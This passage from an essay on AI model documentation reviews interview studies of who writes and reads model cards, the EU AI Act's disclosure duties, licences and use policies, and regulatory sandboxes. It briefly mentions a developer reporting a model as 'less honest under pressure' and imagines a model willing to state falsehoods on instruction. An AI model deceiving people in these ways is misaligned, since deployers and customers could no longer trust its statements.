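The help desk might promise a customer a refund on a sale item, against the shop's policy. The system may have retrieved last year's policy page. The prompt may include an instruction to keep customers happy no matter what. Or the model may have made the mistake despite having the right page and a sensible prompt. The engineer could paste in the correct page by hand and ask again. If the answer is now right, retrieval is probably the cause. If it is still wrong, she has to choose between rewriting the prompt and replacing the model. A developer's document could save her some work here if it included a figure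 for how often the model contradicts a text it has been given, because she could then see whether the failure is a known weakness.

It is unclear whether any of the 19 interviewees looked for such a figure. The interviews covered evaluation practices, their difficulties, how they had changed, how they were organised and the tools people used. They did not cover developers' documents as a separate topic, so the study is weak evidence about whether practitioners read those documents. It does establish that people who build on someone else's model still have a lot to find out after choosing it.

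Jiang's interviews suggest why deployers might test even a model that comes with a full card. Participants complained of missing information and of gaps between developers' claims and actual performance. In the process that Jiang and colleagues reconstructed from the interviews, engineers select a model, evaluate it on their own task, and may go back and select another. If they use the card, it helps them draw up a shortlist, and they make the final choice based on their own results.

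### Buyers, lawyers and hospitals

Most of these participants were technical or product staff. In a large organisation, lawyers, security staff and a procurement department may also have to approve a purchase. These reviewers have the best reason to read a supplier's documents closely, but researchers have written much less about them.

*S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2026) summarises a one-day discussion in September 2025, in which ten practitioners from eight companies talked about the security of the software they get from others. They found it hard to choose outside models that they could trust. Their teams often relied on agreements with the supplier and on internal checks, and they also considered where the data would be stored, whether the model met the applicable rules and whether the legal department approved. The account of how they choose models does not mention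 model cards. A lawyer may well read one before giving approval, but the summary is too brief to show this. The findings also support only limited generalisation, because there were few companies and all of them were active in software security.

Balayn's sample included ten people in legal and risk roles, though the published results seldom separate their views from everyone else's. In the preliminary version of the paper, customer organisations whose own employees would use the model were mainly concerned about accuracy, while those that would offer it to the public also worried about offensive output. For the retailer, the same card would therefore need to cover accuracy for an internal search tool, and both accuracy and offensive output for a help desk.

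Balayn and colleagues describe research by Jacob Browne and others on clinicians' trust in AI. Clinicians considered how the developers had collected the training data, which is the sort of fact that belongs in documentation, and also which team had built the system. Winecoff and Bogen mention a project on documenting healthcare data in which machine-learning experts concentrated on what the dataset contained, while healthcare experts wanted details about the diagnoses and how the data were collected. If only a hospital's technical staff read a supplier's documents, the hospital might miss things its doctors would have noticed.

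None of these studies set out to follow a procurement team, a hospital or a public authority as it worked through a supplier's documents, or to examine how deployers read the long system cards that Anthropic and OpenAI publish. We can therefore only guess how the retailer's staff would handle 200 pages, based on how other people treat wikis, white papers and much shorter cards. One expert in the laboratory study by Crisan and colleagues doubted that many people on the job would read even a standard model card all the way through.

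### Do documents start conversations, or does reputation replace them?

Most of the evidence that conversation matters comes from inside companies, where a reader can find the author and both have the same employer. Between companies, the interviews contain more examples of people relying on a name, a contract or a long relationship. Reputation therefore seems to be the stronger influence on the choice of supplier, though it was not enough for the twelve participants in Balayn's study who also wanted technical assurance.

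Customers have a better chance of discussing a model with its supplier after the purchase, if they are large enough to get help. The suppliers in Balayn's study had consultants who answered customers' questions and helped them fix problems. A consultant who also reports what she learns to the developers comes close to the ambassador model. A customer could ask her what a limitation listed in a document means for refunds. A small shop that buys access online has the document but may have nobody to ask.

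Documents may also help to create the reputation that customers seem to rely on instead of reading them. If research papers count as a sign of ability, a customer can be impressed by them without reading any. A long system card could likewise reassure a retailer who has noticed only its length. This would be bad for everyone who relies on the contents, because a careless card of the same length would reassure the retailer just as well.

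Researchers could find out whether customers use model cards or merely take comfort from their existence by looking at what customers do when a card contains bad news. Suppose a developer reports that its new model is more willing than the last one to state falsehoods on instruction. If customers use the card, some of them should ask about the result, change their prompts or delay the upgrade. Otherwise, their questions and plans should be much the same as after a card with no bad news. Support records and interviews shortly after a release could show the difference, but asking people whether they value documentation could not.

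One product manager in Balayn's study was uneasy about how much the organisation took on trust. The supplier had held working sessions with its customers to understand their needs, which had helped establish it as an authority. "Maybe it's a bad thing," the manager said, and wondered whether the rule should be "trust but verify". For a customer in that position, the most useful page of a system card may be the one with the worst results, because engineers can start their own testing there.

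## Interviews with people who write the documentation

A deployer's engineers can start from the worst results in a model card only if someone at the developer decides to publish them. In *Navigating Uncertainties*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 17 developers in the United States and the European Union how they make such decisions. All had documented generative models, which produce text, images or speech, on Hugging Face or GitHub. Fourteen fine-tuned existing models, so they also had experience of relying on someone else's card. Nine also let the researchers study their published documents.

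The developers were unsure what belongs in a model card, what they could know about a model, how to measure and report it, and who in the chain should document it. They had volunteered for a study of documentation, so they probably care about it more than most people who upload a model.

### Readers who don't write back

Developers decide what to put in a card partly based on who they expect to read it. One participant, who fine-tunes models for creative writing, said that users often skip the documentation and ask on Discord, a chat service, what the model does and whether they need to know anything else. He thought that people in open-source communities preferred "word of mouth". Another disliked reading "a very long page" himself and would rather skim something short and experiment with the model.

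Both seem to have pictured readers much like themselves. An answer on Discord may suit a hobbyist, but the retailer's compliance officer will probably never see it.

Participants who had made more effort got little feedback. One had worked on an academic group's foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others build on) and documented its ethical issues at length, but he never got any feedback on the section on bias and limitations. Another participant's team had removed material from its training data when the owners opted out, and attacked its own model to find faults. "We never really had any positive feedback on this," he said of the section on bias. People mostly told him it was good but unnecessary.

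Tang and colleagues found that such experiences strengthened developers' belief that these sections had little value. Some wrote only what the platform required. One of the documents in the study covers limitations and bias in a single sentence that could apply to almost any language model.

*When Models Meet Users* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) classified 662 discussion threads about 38 much-discussed models on Hugging Face. Documentation came up in 43 threads, example code in 29, and the quality of the model's output in 53. People reported README code that did not run, and one pointed out a misspelt command. Only two threads were about bias and fairness. This may be because anyone who copies broken code finds out within seconds, whereas a shop might need thousands of conversations to notice that its help desk treats some customers worse than others.

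Developers can easily misread a lack of feedback from deployers. A retailer that heeds a model card's warning and has staff check every refund has no reason to tell the developer, who may conclude that nobody read the warning. Tang and colleagues interviewed only people who write documentation, so they could not find out how often this happens.

### What belongs in a card

Open-source programmers have long documented their code, but mostly to explain how to run, modify and build on it. Some also object to restrictions on how people may use software. Participants therefore doubted whether a section on harms and unsuitable uses belonged on an open platform.

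They also doubted whether they could measure what such a section should cover. The participant whose team had attacked its own model tested it with FairFace, a set of photographs for detecting bias by gender, race and age. The test was easy to run, and he could compare results with other developers who had used it. He did not report on hallucinations because he rarely saw companies use benchmarks for them. Another participant said he would pick whatever was easiest to quantify. He was happy to report reliability but considered bias and toxicity "way too hard", comparing them to sarcasm, which differs between cultures.

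Tang and colleagues point out that researchers do measure toxicity across cultures, so these developers were going by what seemed feasible to them. The card doesn't show this. If the retailer's manager finds a bias score and nothing about hallucinations, she may think hallucinations are the smaller problem, when the developer just had no familiar test for them.

Developers sometimes withheld information. One participant said that some of his training data was copyrighted and that distributing it could cause legal trouble. Such participants might give the size of a dataset but leave out details that could reveal a violation. Others worried that publishing a dataset would help competitors. When asked why his documentation lacked detailed limitations, one participant replied, "why would anyone want to share their weaknesses". Another, at a start-up selling small, efficient models, believed that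 benchmarks for hallucinations and bias existed but said the company was focusing on efficiency first.

"Uncertainty" doesn't accurately describe some of this, because the start-up had decided what to promote. A clearer template or a training course probably wouldn't change that decision, but a customer who refused to buy without the missing results might.

### How to measure and report it

Developers who run tests still have to choose which results to publish. One participant complained that fair comparison was difficult because some competitors reported only the looser of two scores on IFEval, a test of how well a model follows instructions. The start-up's developer published general benchmark scores, although he didn't entirely trust them, because they gave users "some first insights" into whether a model was good or bad. The creative-writing developer left such scores out because he knew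 of no good benchmark for storytelling and saw no point in telling novelists how well the model answered maths questions. He judged progress by giving each version the same prompt and reading the results.

His choice seems sensible, but a reader could take the gap for carelessness. One line explaining how he compared the versions would have prevented that.

Intended use was even harder to describe. One participant had once built a model that detected empathy in text and could say exactly what it was for, but he could not do the same for a large language model. He said his list of misuses was largely guesswork, so he asked colleagues to try the model and consulted his company's lawyers, who knew of kinds of misuse he hadn't thought of.

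General-purpose models have made this problem larger, but developers of narrower models struggled with it too. It is therefore older than Tang and colleagues suggest when they contrast generative models with earlier ones. *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation* (Chang and Custis, 2022) reports interviews with 24 practitioners at AI platform companies, large technology firms and consultancies. Several found questions about future uses and misuses particularly difficult, and one explained, "We don't know what we don't know."

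The quality of a risk section depended heavily on who was available to write it. At the company that used FairFace, an ethics team approached the developers and helped with the section on bias, risks and limitations. The participant described it as the only part of the card "not written by developers". The academic group had no dedicated safety team. Its members tried to provoke bad answers themselves but could not determine what kinds of hallucinations occurred or how often, so they could only warn users that such models are prone to hallucinate.

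The documents show the same contrast. In one model card, a developer with organisational support described giving the model photographs of people and asking it to write a CV, a dating profile and an account of a recent arrest for each, to see whether the results varied with gender or race. The developer also disclosed that the model will offer a medical diagnosis if asked, which a pharmacy planning a help desk could act on straight away. A more typical card has only stock warnings, such as that the model "may" produce stereotypes.

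Having specialists write some sections can also make it harder for deployers to get answers. If a deployer asks about a section that the ethics team wrote, the developers who receive the question may not be able to explain it.

### Up the chain and down the chain

Even with a good test and a willing writer, participants were unsure whose job it was to write the documentation. One acknowledged that his model might treat men and women differently, but saw no need to report it. He reasoned that the dataset was public, so people already knew what was in it, and that somebody else might be testing for bias anyway. This reasoning shifts responsibility to whoever published the data or the base model.

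Other interviewees placed responsibility on the people who use the model. The creative-writing developer wanted a licence under which the model's owner takes no responsibility for what anyone does with it. "The documentation doesn't prevent any risk," he said, because the risk lies with whoever uses the model. Another participant's team pasted the same disclaimer into every card. The start-up's developer wrote in the card that anyone who wanted to know the model's quality should check it again in their own final use.

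Widder and Nafus (2022) had heard similar things when they interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*. They use "dislocated accountability" to describe what happens when people acknowledge a harm but regard addressing it as somebody else's job, nearly always at another point in the chain. One engineer, who had built a translation demo from existing components, did not take full responsibility for the open-source framework underneath it and believed that "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". He also assumed that any engineer who picked up his work would know about bias in translation. Widder and Nafus thought he was stating what he took to be a fact, not making an excuse.

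They trace this attitude partly to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts that a programmer can use without knowing how they work inside. Modularity lets people build large systems, but people who work this way also learn to treat whatever happens outside their own part as outside their job. To write a model card, a developer has to do the opposite and imagine where the part will end up.

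The help desk example shows how a risk can go untested even when two model cards discuss limitations. Suppose a laboratory tests its base model for false statements in general and leaves the testing of refund promises to whoever builds a shop assistant. A software firm then fine-tunes the model for retailers, assuming that the laboratory has dealt with honesty and that each shop will test the model on its own policies. The retailer finds a limitations section in both cards and concludes that two sets of experts have covered the subject, but nobody has tested whether the fine-tuned model promises refunds that the shop does not give.

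The laboratory's results may no longer apply once a model has been fine-tuned. Tang and colleagues cite an industry study in which some fine-tuned models were 21 times more likely than their parent models to produce toxic content.

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), an analysis of AI supply chains, calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each participant can plausibly blame another. Better cards would help with only part of this. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains why the organisation at the end of the chain may not know about a risk. A supplier may keep the risk confidential or not know that it has created one, or the risk may come from a combination of parts and appear only in use. A franker card could deal with confidentiality, but somebody has to test the combined system to find a risk that comes from the combination.

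### What a developer can fairly leave to others

The best defence of the developer who told users to check again is that nobody can test a general-purpose model in every shop, school and clinic that might download it. The start-up tested models for particular customers on the tasks those customers cared about, but used standard benchmarks for its open models because it didn't know who would use them. Local testing is sound advice, since the retailer's own prompt and policy pages will affect the answers. Tang and colleagues agree that performance depends on context, though they worry that passing on the responsibility leaves gaps.

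When a developer leaves testing to deployers, it can help them by saying what it has already tested and found. An engineer at a retailer who was told only to "check the model in your own use" wouldn't know where to begin. She could do much more with a note that the developer had tested general knowledge in English, had not tested whether the model keeps to a company's policies, and had seen more errors in long conversations. She would then test refund questions and put some of them at the end of long chats.

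Deployers can't document some facts about a model themselves. The retailer can test for invented refunds, but it can't work out from the model's answers exactly what was in the training data. Tang and colleagues suggest that platforms give each party a visible role. The maker of a foundation model would document the training data, a fine-tuner would report tests in its specialist area, and a deployer would keep the list of intended and unintended uses up to date. This would expose the gap in the help desk example, because the section under the software firm's name would be empty. It would work less well if the retailer had neither the staff nor the inclination to maintain a public list for a model it got from somebody else.

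### A tool that prompts the writer

Researchers had earlier tried to improve model cards by changing how people write them. In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) first audited 132 documents from Hugging Face, GitHub and companies, using 22 yes-or-no questions. They took the questions from Mitchell and colleagues' original proposal without asking users, so the audit measures how far the documents depart from that template, although they present the result as a gap between what users need and what developers provide.

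We can still learn about the writers from the documents themselves. The Hugging Face cards contained about as much of the recommended information as GitHub README files that didn't claim to be model cards, so the label apparently made little difference. In 45 of the 132 documents, the developer linked to an academic paper without summarising its main points, which helps few readers without a research background. One of the better cards, for an Nvidia model that detects people and bags in images, includes a warning that the model may fail on objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels or in dark lighting, which a shop could check against its own cameras.

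Bhat and colleagues then built DocML, an add-on for the notebooks where data scientists write and run code. It displays the sections of a model card beside the code, explains each one, links to good examples and warns the writer about empty sections before export. It also links parts of the card to the code they describe, so a writer who changes one can find the other.

Sixteen data scientists tried two tasks of about 20 minutes each, half of them with DocML and half without. They received a notebook and a poor model card that contradicted the notebook in three places. They had to choose between two models and complete the card, then build a new model and update the card. Everyone had heard about the model card proposal beforehand.

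Three of the eight people with DocML wrote about ethics, while none of the eight without it did. They noted, for example, that the model used race as an input. This is encouraging but weak evidence. If the same three people would have written about ethics in either group, all three would still end up in the DocML group by chance one time in ten. A technical fault also kept one of the three from using DocML until the end of the second task.

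DocML did not make the cards more accurate. Each group had 24 planted contradictions to find, three per person, and the group with DocML fixed nine and the other group fixed ten. DocML did help most of its users keep the notebook and the card consistent when they made changes, and it saved them from scrolling through the code to find the relevant part.

Newer projects use a language model to draft the card, as in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026), but neither prompts nor drafts can supply what deployers have learned from using the model. No deployer took part in the DocML trial. Bhat and colleagues argued that data scientists should not write cards alone, and left for future work whether cards could serve as boundary objects between data scientists and software engineers.

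### Reasons to write, and clients who answer

Chang and Custis found that many practitioners had little personal reason to write good documentation. It did not count towards promotion, and some engineers preferred to spend the time building things. The founder of one start-up called documentation a "luxury". A participant who led documentation at a large company said that writers themselves get very little out of model cards. If the information is already in someone's head, that participant asked, "why do I have to take the time to write it?"

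Companies had found ways to get documentation written, such as refusing to launch a product without it or making it a required project deliverable. These rules give people a reason to finish a document but don't specify what it should contain. Some participants struggled to choose the right level of detail because they did not know who their readers were. One feared both producing "a wall of documentation" that nobody would read and leaving out the model's limitations.

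People who worked for clients had a better way to decide, because they knew who their readers were, could get feedback from them and had a commercial reason to act on it. One consultant said the team often revised its documents several times in response to client feedback, partly because it did not want to hear that the documentation was bad. But some clients told consultants not to prioritize documentation, and one participant said that most people seemed to "call tech support before reading docs". Even those calls can be useful if the person who answers them passes the questions on to the writer.

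On open platforms, corrections to code get back to the developer fairly often, while comments on risk sections seem rare. Tang and colleagues propose letting users thank the people who write documentation, and alerting downstream developers when someone updates a card upstream. Thanks might have persuaded the academic developer that somebody had read the section on bias. But to correct a card, a developer needs to hear that the help desk promised refunds even after the retailer had followed the card's advice. A client waiting for the next version has a reason to report that, while a retailer that downloaded the model for free may find it easier to switch to another.

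## Documentation required by law or contract

If a developer leaves the risk section of a voluntary model card blank, users can only ask for more. A law or contract can give readers a right to the information, but it also affects who decides what the documents cover. Lawmakers decide what developers have to document under the European Union's AI Act, while a developer's lawyers write the licence or use policy that sets out what the deployer may do.

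### What developers owe, and to whom

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Article 53* gives the current text of the main duties. Three of them require documents for different readers. Providers of finished AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that rates job applicants, will have to supply a fourth document, the instructions for use.

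| Document | Who writes it | Who may see it | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Model developer | The Commission's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Training, testing and evaluation results |
| Information for integrators | Model developer | Firms that plan to build the model into a system | Intended tasks, use policy, licence, technical details, data sources |
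| Training summary | Model developer | Everyone | The content used for training |
| Instructions for use | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployers of that system | Purpose, accuracy, risks, human oversight |

The authorities can therefore demand a model's test results, but firms that build on the model have no such explicit right. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum information these firms must receive. The list includes the number of parameters, the maximum size of inputs and the origin of the training data, but no evaluation results. A software firm building the retailer's help desk could receive everything on the list without learning how often the model gives wrong answers.

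Besides the items on the list, Article 53 requires information that gives these firms "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. A developer that completed the list but omitted a serious known weakness might well break this rule. That would be harder to prove than a missing licence, because the software firm would have to argue about what a good understanding requires. The European Commission can amend the list as technology develops, so it could add test results without a new law.

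Article 53 also protects trade secrets, and the authorities must keep what they receive confidential. The retailer therefore can't count on getting the results from them.

The retailer's rights to information also depend on how it acquires the help desk, even if the underlying model is the same. If it buys a finished product, EU law treats it as a deployer, and Article 53 gives it only the public training summary. If its own engineers build the help desk on a developer's model, the retailer may count as the provider of an AI system, which would entitle it to the information for integrators.

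Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with Article 53. According to Chae and colleagues, the Code's signatories include major AI developers, and its Model Documentation Form is meant to work as a model card. The form covers training data, limitations and restrictions on use. A developer that follows neither the Code nor an official European standard must satisfy the Commission in some other way.

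Many open models are exempt from the first two duties in the table. To qualify, a model must have a free and open-source licence, and its weights and information on its architecture and use must be public. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training uses more than 10²⁵ operations. Chae and colleagues point out that a developer can often publish the required information in a model card. A card that describes the architecture and explains how to run the model, but contains little about its limitations, could therefore help exempt its developer from having to explain those limitations to firms that build on the model.

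### Instructions that deployers have to understand

The instructions for use come closest to what the retailer would ask for. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires them to be "relevant, accessible and comprehensible to deployers", so whether they meet the legal standard depends partly on the reader. The provider must state the system's intended purpose, the accuracy a deployer can expect, and what could change it. The provider must also describe foreseeable misuse that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, and explain the measures for human oversight. Where appropriate, it must report how the system performs for particular groups of people, as Mitchell and colleagues recommended for model cards.

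Suppose the retailer buys a tool for ranking job applicants from a software firm that built it on a laboratory's model. The laboratory's benchmark scores will not be enough for the firm's instructions, because Article 13 requires the accuracy for which the finished system has been tested. This requirement would help close a gap found in the interviews with developers, where people at each point in the chain left testing to someone else. The firm must also give its contact details, which were rare in the model cards that Puhlfürß and colleagues read, but Article 13 sets no deadline for answering a deployer who writes in.

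The retailer's help desk for parcels and refunds is probably not high-risk, so it would come without these instructions. Even the hiring tool may not have them for some time, because in July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus and postponed the high-risk rules, which had been due to apply on 2 August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 13*, part of an online edition of the Act, Article 13 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the sensitive areas listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk under the product-safety laws in Annex I. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the same date for Annex III.

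According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the amendments, the delay was needed because technical standards and national arrangements for supervising and assessing systems were late, which made compliance more burdensome than lawmakers had expected. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds that the amendments took effect on 27 July and simplified documentation duties for smaller companies.

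The delay may last longer for older products. The German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte explains in *Digital Omnibus AI* that the high-risk rules will generally cover systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the new date. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 and then stays much the same could remain outside the rules. No provider has to follow Article 13 yet, so nobody can test whether instructions written to meet its comprehensibility requirement are easier to understand than a model card.

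### Who can enforce these duties

FEDIL's *AI Act update*, from Luxembourg's industry federation, gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for a new set of duties and enforcement powers. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission could now inspect general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that ignores its duties under Article 53 now risks a fine or restricted market access.

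The July amendments also give the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising many AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. Anthropic's chat service, which runs on the company's own models, appears to fit this description. The Office may inspect premises, copy records, question staff and order access to such a system. It may also act on complaints and fine companies that give it incorrect or misleading information.

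A national authority would normally supervise a help desk that an independent software firm builds on Anthropic's model. If the help desk starts promising customers refunds that don't exist, a retailer using it may not know which regulator to approach if it can't tell whether the model or the surrounding software is at fault.

### California's public protocols

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since 1 January 2026, covers far fewer companies. Among other things, it requires large frontier developers to publish a protocol for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, according to Chae and colleagues. A developer counts as large if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and has annual revenue above $500 million. Few open models have been trained with anywhere near that much computation.

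Anyone can read these protocols, whereas the EU's technical documentation goes only to the authorities. But the protocols are about catastrophes, so they would not help the retailer deal with false refund promises.

### Use policies and the licences that undercut them

Developers also set rules for deployers. Of the 500 popular open models that Chae and colleagues examined, 425 had an explicit licence, but only 106 (21.2 per cent) had an acceptable use policy. The 106 exclude Alibaba's Qwen models, which make up another 19.2 per cent of the sample and would raise the share to 40.4 per cent. Alibaba has published a usage policy for them, but neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. Excluding them seems fairer to deployers, who could read a model's card and licence carefully and still not know that the policy exists.

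In many cases the licence also contradicts the policy. More than 61 per cent of the models had permissive open-source licences, most often Apache 2.0 or MIT. Apache grants broad rights to use and redistribute the work without requiring anyone to accept the licence first, and it lists all the conditions for redistribution. Under the standard definition of open source, a licence cannot exclude particular fields of use. A developer that publishes a model under Apache and bans certain uses on a separate web page has therefore permitted those uses in one document and tried to prohibit them in another. Chae and colleagues conclude that the licence will often prevail.

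They give other reasons to doubt that these policies can be enforced. A use policy normally binds someone only if they have agreed to it or at least had proper notice, and American courts have been reluctant to enforce terms that a website merely links to. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer usually can't see what they do with it. A company that sells access to a model on its own servers has more control, because it can watch for violations and cut customers off. So the retailer would have more reason to worry about breaking Claude's use policy than a downloaded Qwen model's.

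Some developers write the restrictions into the licence itself. Meta does this for its Llama models, and a user who violates the restrictions can lose the right to use the model. This avoids the contradiction, but such a licence relies on copyright. American courts have not settled whether copyright covers a model's weights, and Chae and colleagues think weights are less likely to be covered than ordinary program code, because copyright requires a human author.

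One proposed revision of the Apache licence would attach the use policy and replace the usual copyright notice with the model card. The proposal also includes a template for a "safety card", with spaces for out-of-scope uses and known failures, and a check that the card, policy and licence agree. These are drafts that no court has ruled on, and the team behind them did not test them with deployers.

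If regulators adopt the usual definition of open source, a licence that bans certain uses would not qualify for the open-source exemption in Article 53 of the EU AI Act. Developers could then avoid some of their documentation duties by choosing a licence without such bans, which would weaken their use policies.

The Chae team also considers the general objection to disclosure rules that nutrition labels and privacy notices often fail to inform their intended readers. The team replies that people who build on models are more sophisticated than ordinary consumers. This is true of many engineers, but less so of the analysts who struggled with a standard model card in Crisan and colleagues' study. A retailer's manager may also be closer to an ordinary consumer than the team assumes.

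### One sentence with three purposes

If a developer writes, "This model is not for final decisions about refunds," the sentence could inform the retailer, prohibit that use, or protect the developer in a later dispute.

The sentence informs the retailer only if it is true and the right person reads it. The retailer does not have to agree to anything, and may decide that having staff approve each refund solves the problem. If the developer names the weakness, such as a tendency to invent promises late in long conversations, the retailer can also test for it.

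A developer can ban a use without a technical reason, but the ban needs the retailer's agreement, or at least a licence that binds the retailer, and some consequence for violations. The restriction on military use in DeepSeek's licence shows what the company will permit, not how well the model would perform. A permitted use can still be a bad idea. If a compliance officer searches a use policy for the word "refunds" and finds nothing, they learn only that the developer does not object to that use.

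The sentence may help shift liability even if nobody reads it until something has gone wrong. The developer can then point to it and argue that the retailer knowingly took the risk. Whether this argument succeeds depends on the law and the contract, including any general disclaimer in the licence. The chance that it will succeed gives the developer a reason to write broadly. "Do not use this model for any important decision" might protect a developer better than a precise warning about long conversations, but it would be much less useful to an engineer.

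A disclaimer gives a provider only limited protection. An EU ban on AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of people without their consent applies from 2 December 2026. According to the EU's explanation of the ban, a provider that never intended this use can still break the law if the result was foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacked adequate safeguards. Usage restrictions can count as safeguards, but the safeguards must demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce the chance of them, which a statement in a model card is unlikely to do by itself.

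A statement of intended use can also help determine which rules apply. A system may count as high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, and whether it is one depends partly on the purpose its provider has given it. Systems intended only for user assistance or convenience do not have a safety function in this sense. A provider could therefore have a legal reason to describe a product's purpose narrowly, even if a fuller description would help its customers.

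### What people outside the companies suspect

For *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?* (2024), Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova interviewed 19 people who had worked on AI public policy. Thirteen were from civil society organisations and six worked in law or regulation, and most were in the United States. Each interview lasted an hour, and each participant chose a published document to examine, such as a Google model card, a Microsoft Transparency Note or a Meta system card.

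The interviewees thought such documents were valuable, but believed companies used them partly to shape expectations and avoid stricter regulation. Kawakami and colleagues group the interviewees' concerns into four barriers.

One criticism of model documentation is that it puts the company's needs ahead of the people a system affects. One researcher was glad that a model card for face recognition addressed differences in accuracy, but pointed out that communities worried about surveillance had a different concern: "A more accurate Big Brother isn't safer or better." Another noticed that Meta's card for the Instagram feed showed only some of the rules for choosing posts, and wondered whether the company had picked the harmless ones.

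Companies document the models that make them look good. Interviewees most wanted to see documents for unfinished or controversial models, while outside criticism could still change something. They also recognised that a company's lawyers may prefer not to describe harmful uses of its model. Such a warning can protect the company, but can also expose the company to liability by showing that it knew about the danger. Several interviewees wanted a safe way for companies to share this information early.

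The third barrier is relying too much on transparency. One interviewee called transparency the least controversial thing to ask for, because everyone can agree to it and companies don't have to change anything else. A lawyer who read Microsoft's note on a tool for detecting sentiment in text found the limitations so serious that she questioned whether disclosing them was enough to justify selling the product.

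Fourth, documents pass the duty of responsible use to the reader. One interviewee objected to the opening of a Transparency Note because it seemed to tell users to make smart choices instead of explaining how the company's own choices would limit them. Another thought the note's example of an ambiguous sentence was too tidy and wanted one that showed how badly the tool could misread ordinary rude language.

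These are perceptions of companies' motives, and the researchers did not observe how any company decided what to publish. Developers' accounts partly support these perceptions. One developer interviewed by Tang and colleagues asked why anyone would want to share their weaknesses. But Anthropic's report that a new model was "less honest under pressure" is hard to explain as pure self-promotion. The three researchers, who did the work at Microsoft, may also have missed some of the harshest critics, because a few people refused to take part in research funded by the technology industry.

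Legal duties would reduce some of these barriers more than others. A company covered by Article 53 can't document only the models that make it look good, and its lawyers have to weigh the risk of admitting a problem against that of breaking the law. Article 13 puts some responsibility back on the provider by requiring it to describe foreseeable misuse and human oversight. Neither article gives a customer who talks to the help desk anything beyond the public training summary. The barrier about transparency also remains unless a regulator or deployer acts on what it reads.

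### Working out the documents together

A company can work out with officials what a form should contain, instead of sending a finished one to a regulator. The AI Act requires every member state to have at least one regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which a company can develop and test a system with an authority's help. These differ from the closed computing environments, also called sandboxes, that developers use to test models.

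*Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) argues that regulatory sandboxes suit what Lee called boundary negotiating artifacts, documents that groups use while they are still working out what they share. Its example is a small company whose software assesses job applicants. The law requires the software to be robust and fair but doesn't specify how much robustness is enough. The company proposes a test, the authority responds, and the company changes the test or the software. After several rounds they may reach a provisional answer, which they record in a joint exit report that other companies and authorities can learn from.

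The bathtub in the title is a diagram by the sociologist James Coleman. In this version, the law changes how companies work, and lawmakers learn from the companies' experience through regulators and standards bodies. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues conclude that some legal uncertainty is useful because it leaves room for this learning. If officials fix detailed standards too early, companies may treat compliance as a formality, and the standards may soon be out of date.

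EU lawmakers viewed uncertainty less favorably when they postponed the high-risk rules, partly because standards were late. Their position is compatible with that of Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, who still want legal certainty in the end. But vague rules help a company only if it can discuss them with someone, and a small software firm outside the sandbox doesn't get the authority's advice.

The paper makes an argument rather than reporting a trial. It cites workshops in which companies and other groups tried to turn parts of the Act into working requirements. Participants in one workshop found the vague wording a problem but liked that it left room for different views. The paper also examines two proposed technical frameworks, including the Sandbox Configurator, which would let each group enter its requirements in a common machine-readable language and see the results on a dashboard suited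 to its role. Alessio Buscemi, a co-author of the paper, led the team that proposed the Configurator, so the paper's favourable assessment of it is not fully independent.

In *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making*, Landa-Oregi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026) built a tool with a catalogue of tests, a system for running them, a shared dashboard and an automatic report. The team described the concept to ten people at a technology conference, and only the technical ones understood it well. They then showed a prototype to 40 people at an AI festival and to a workshop of 60 that included national authorities. Participants still found it too technical. They also said that some companies would need only simple checks and that others could not classify their own systems.

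The team added checklists and a form for describing a system's purpose and users. At the next edition of the first conference, they presented the new version to 30 people in a session and discussed it with another 40. Both technical and non-technical visitors received it well. Discussion followed the demonstrations, and the researchers analysed it from their own notes. Confidentiality agreements prevented them from publishing quotations or case details. Landa-Oregi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet used the tool over time in a working sandbox.

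They tested whether people understood and liked a prototype. It is still only a proposal that a company and an authority would reach better decisions with it, and so is the six-phase plan for using it from application to exit. The plan assigns tasks to the company developing the system, the authority and the technical experts, but has no separate role for the organisation that will eventually use the system. The retailer would therefore probably see the hiring tool's documents only after the others had agreed on them.
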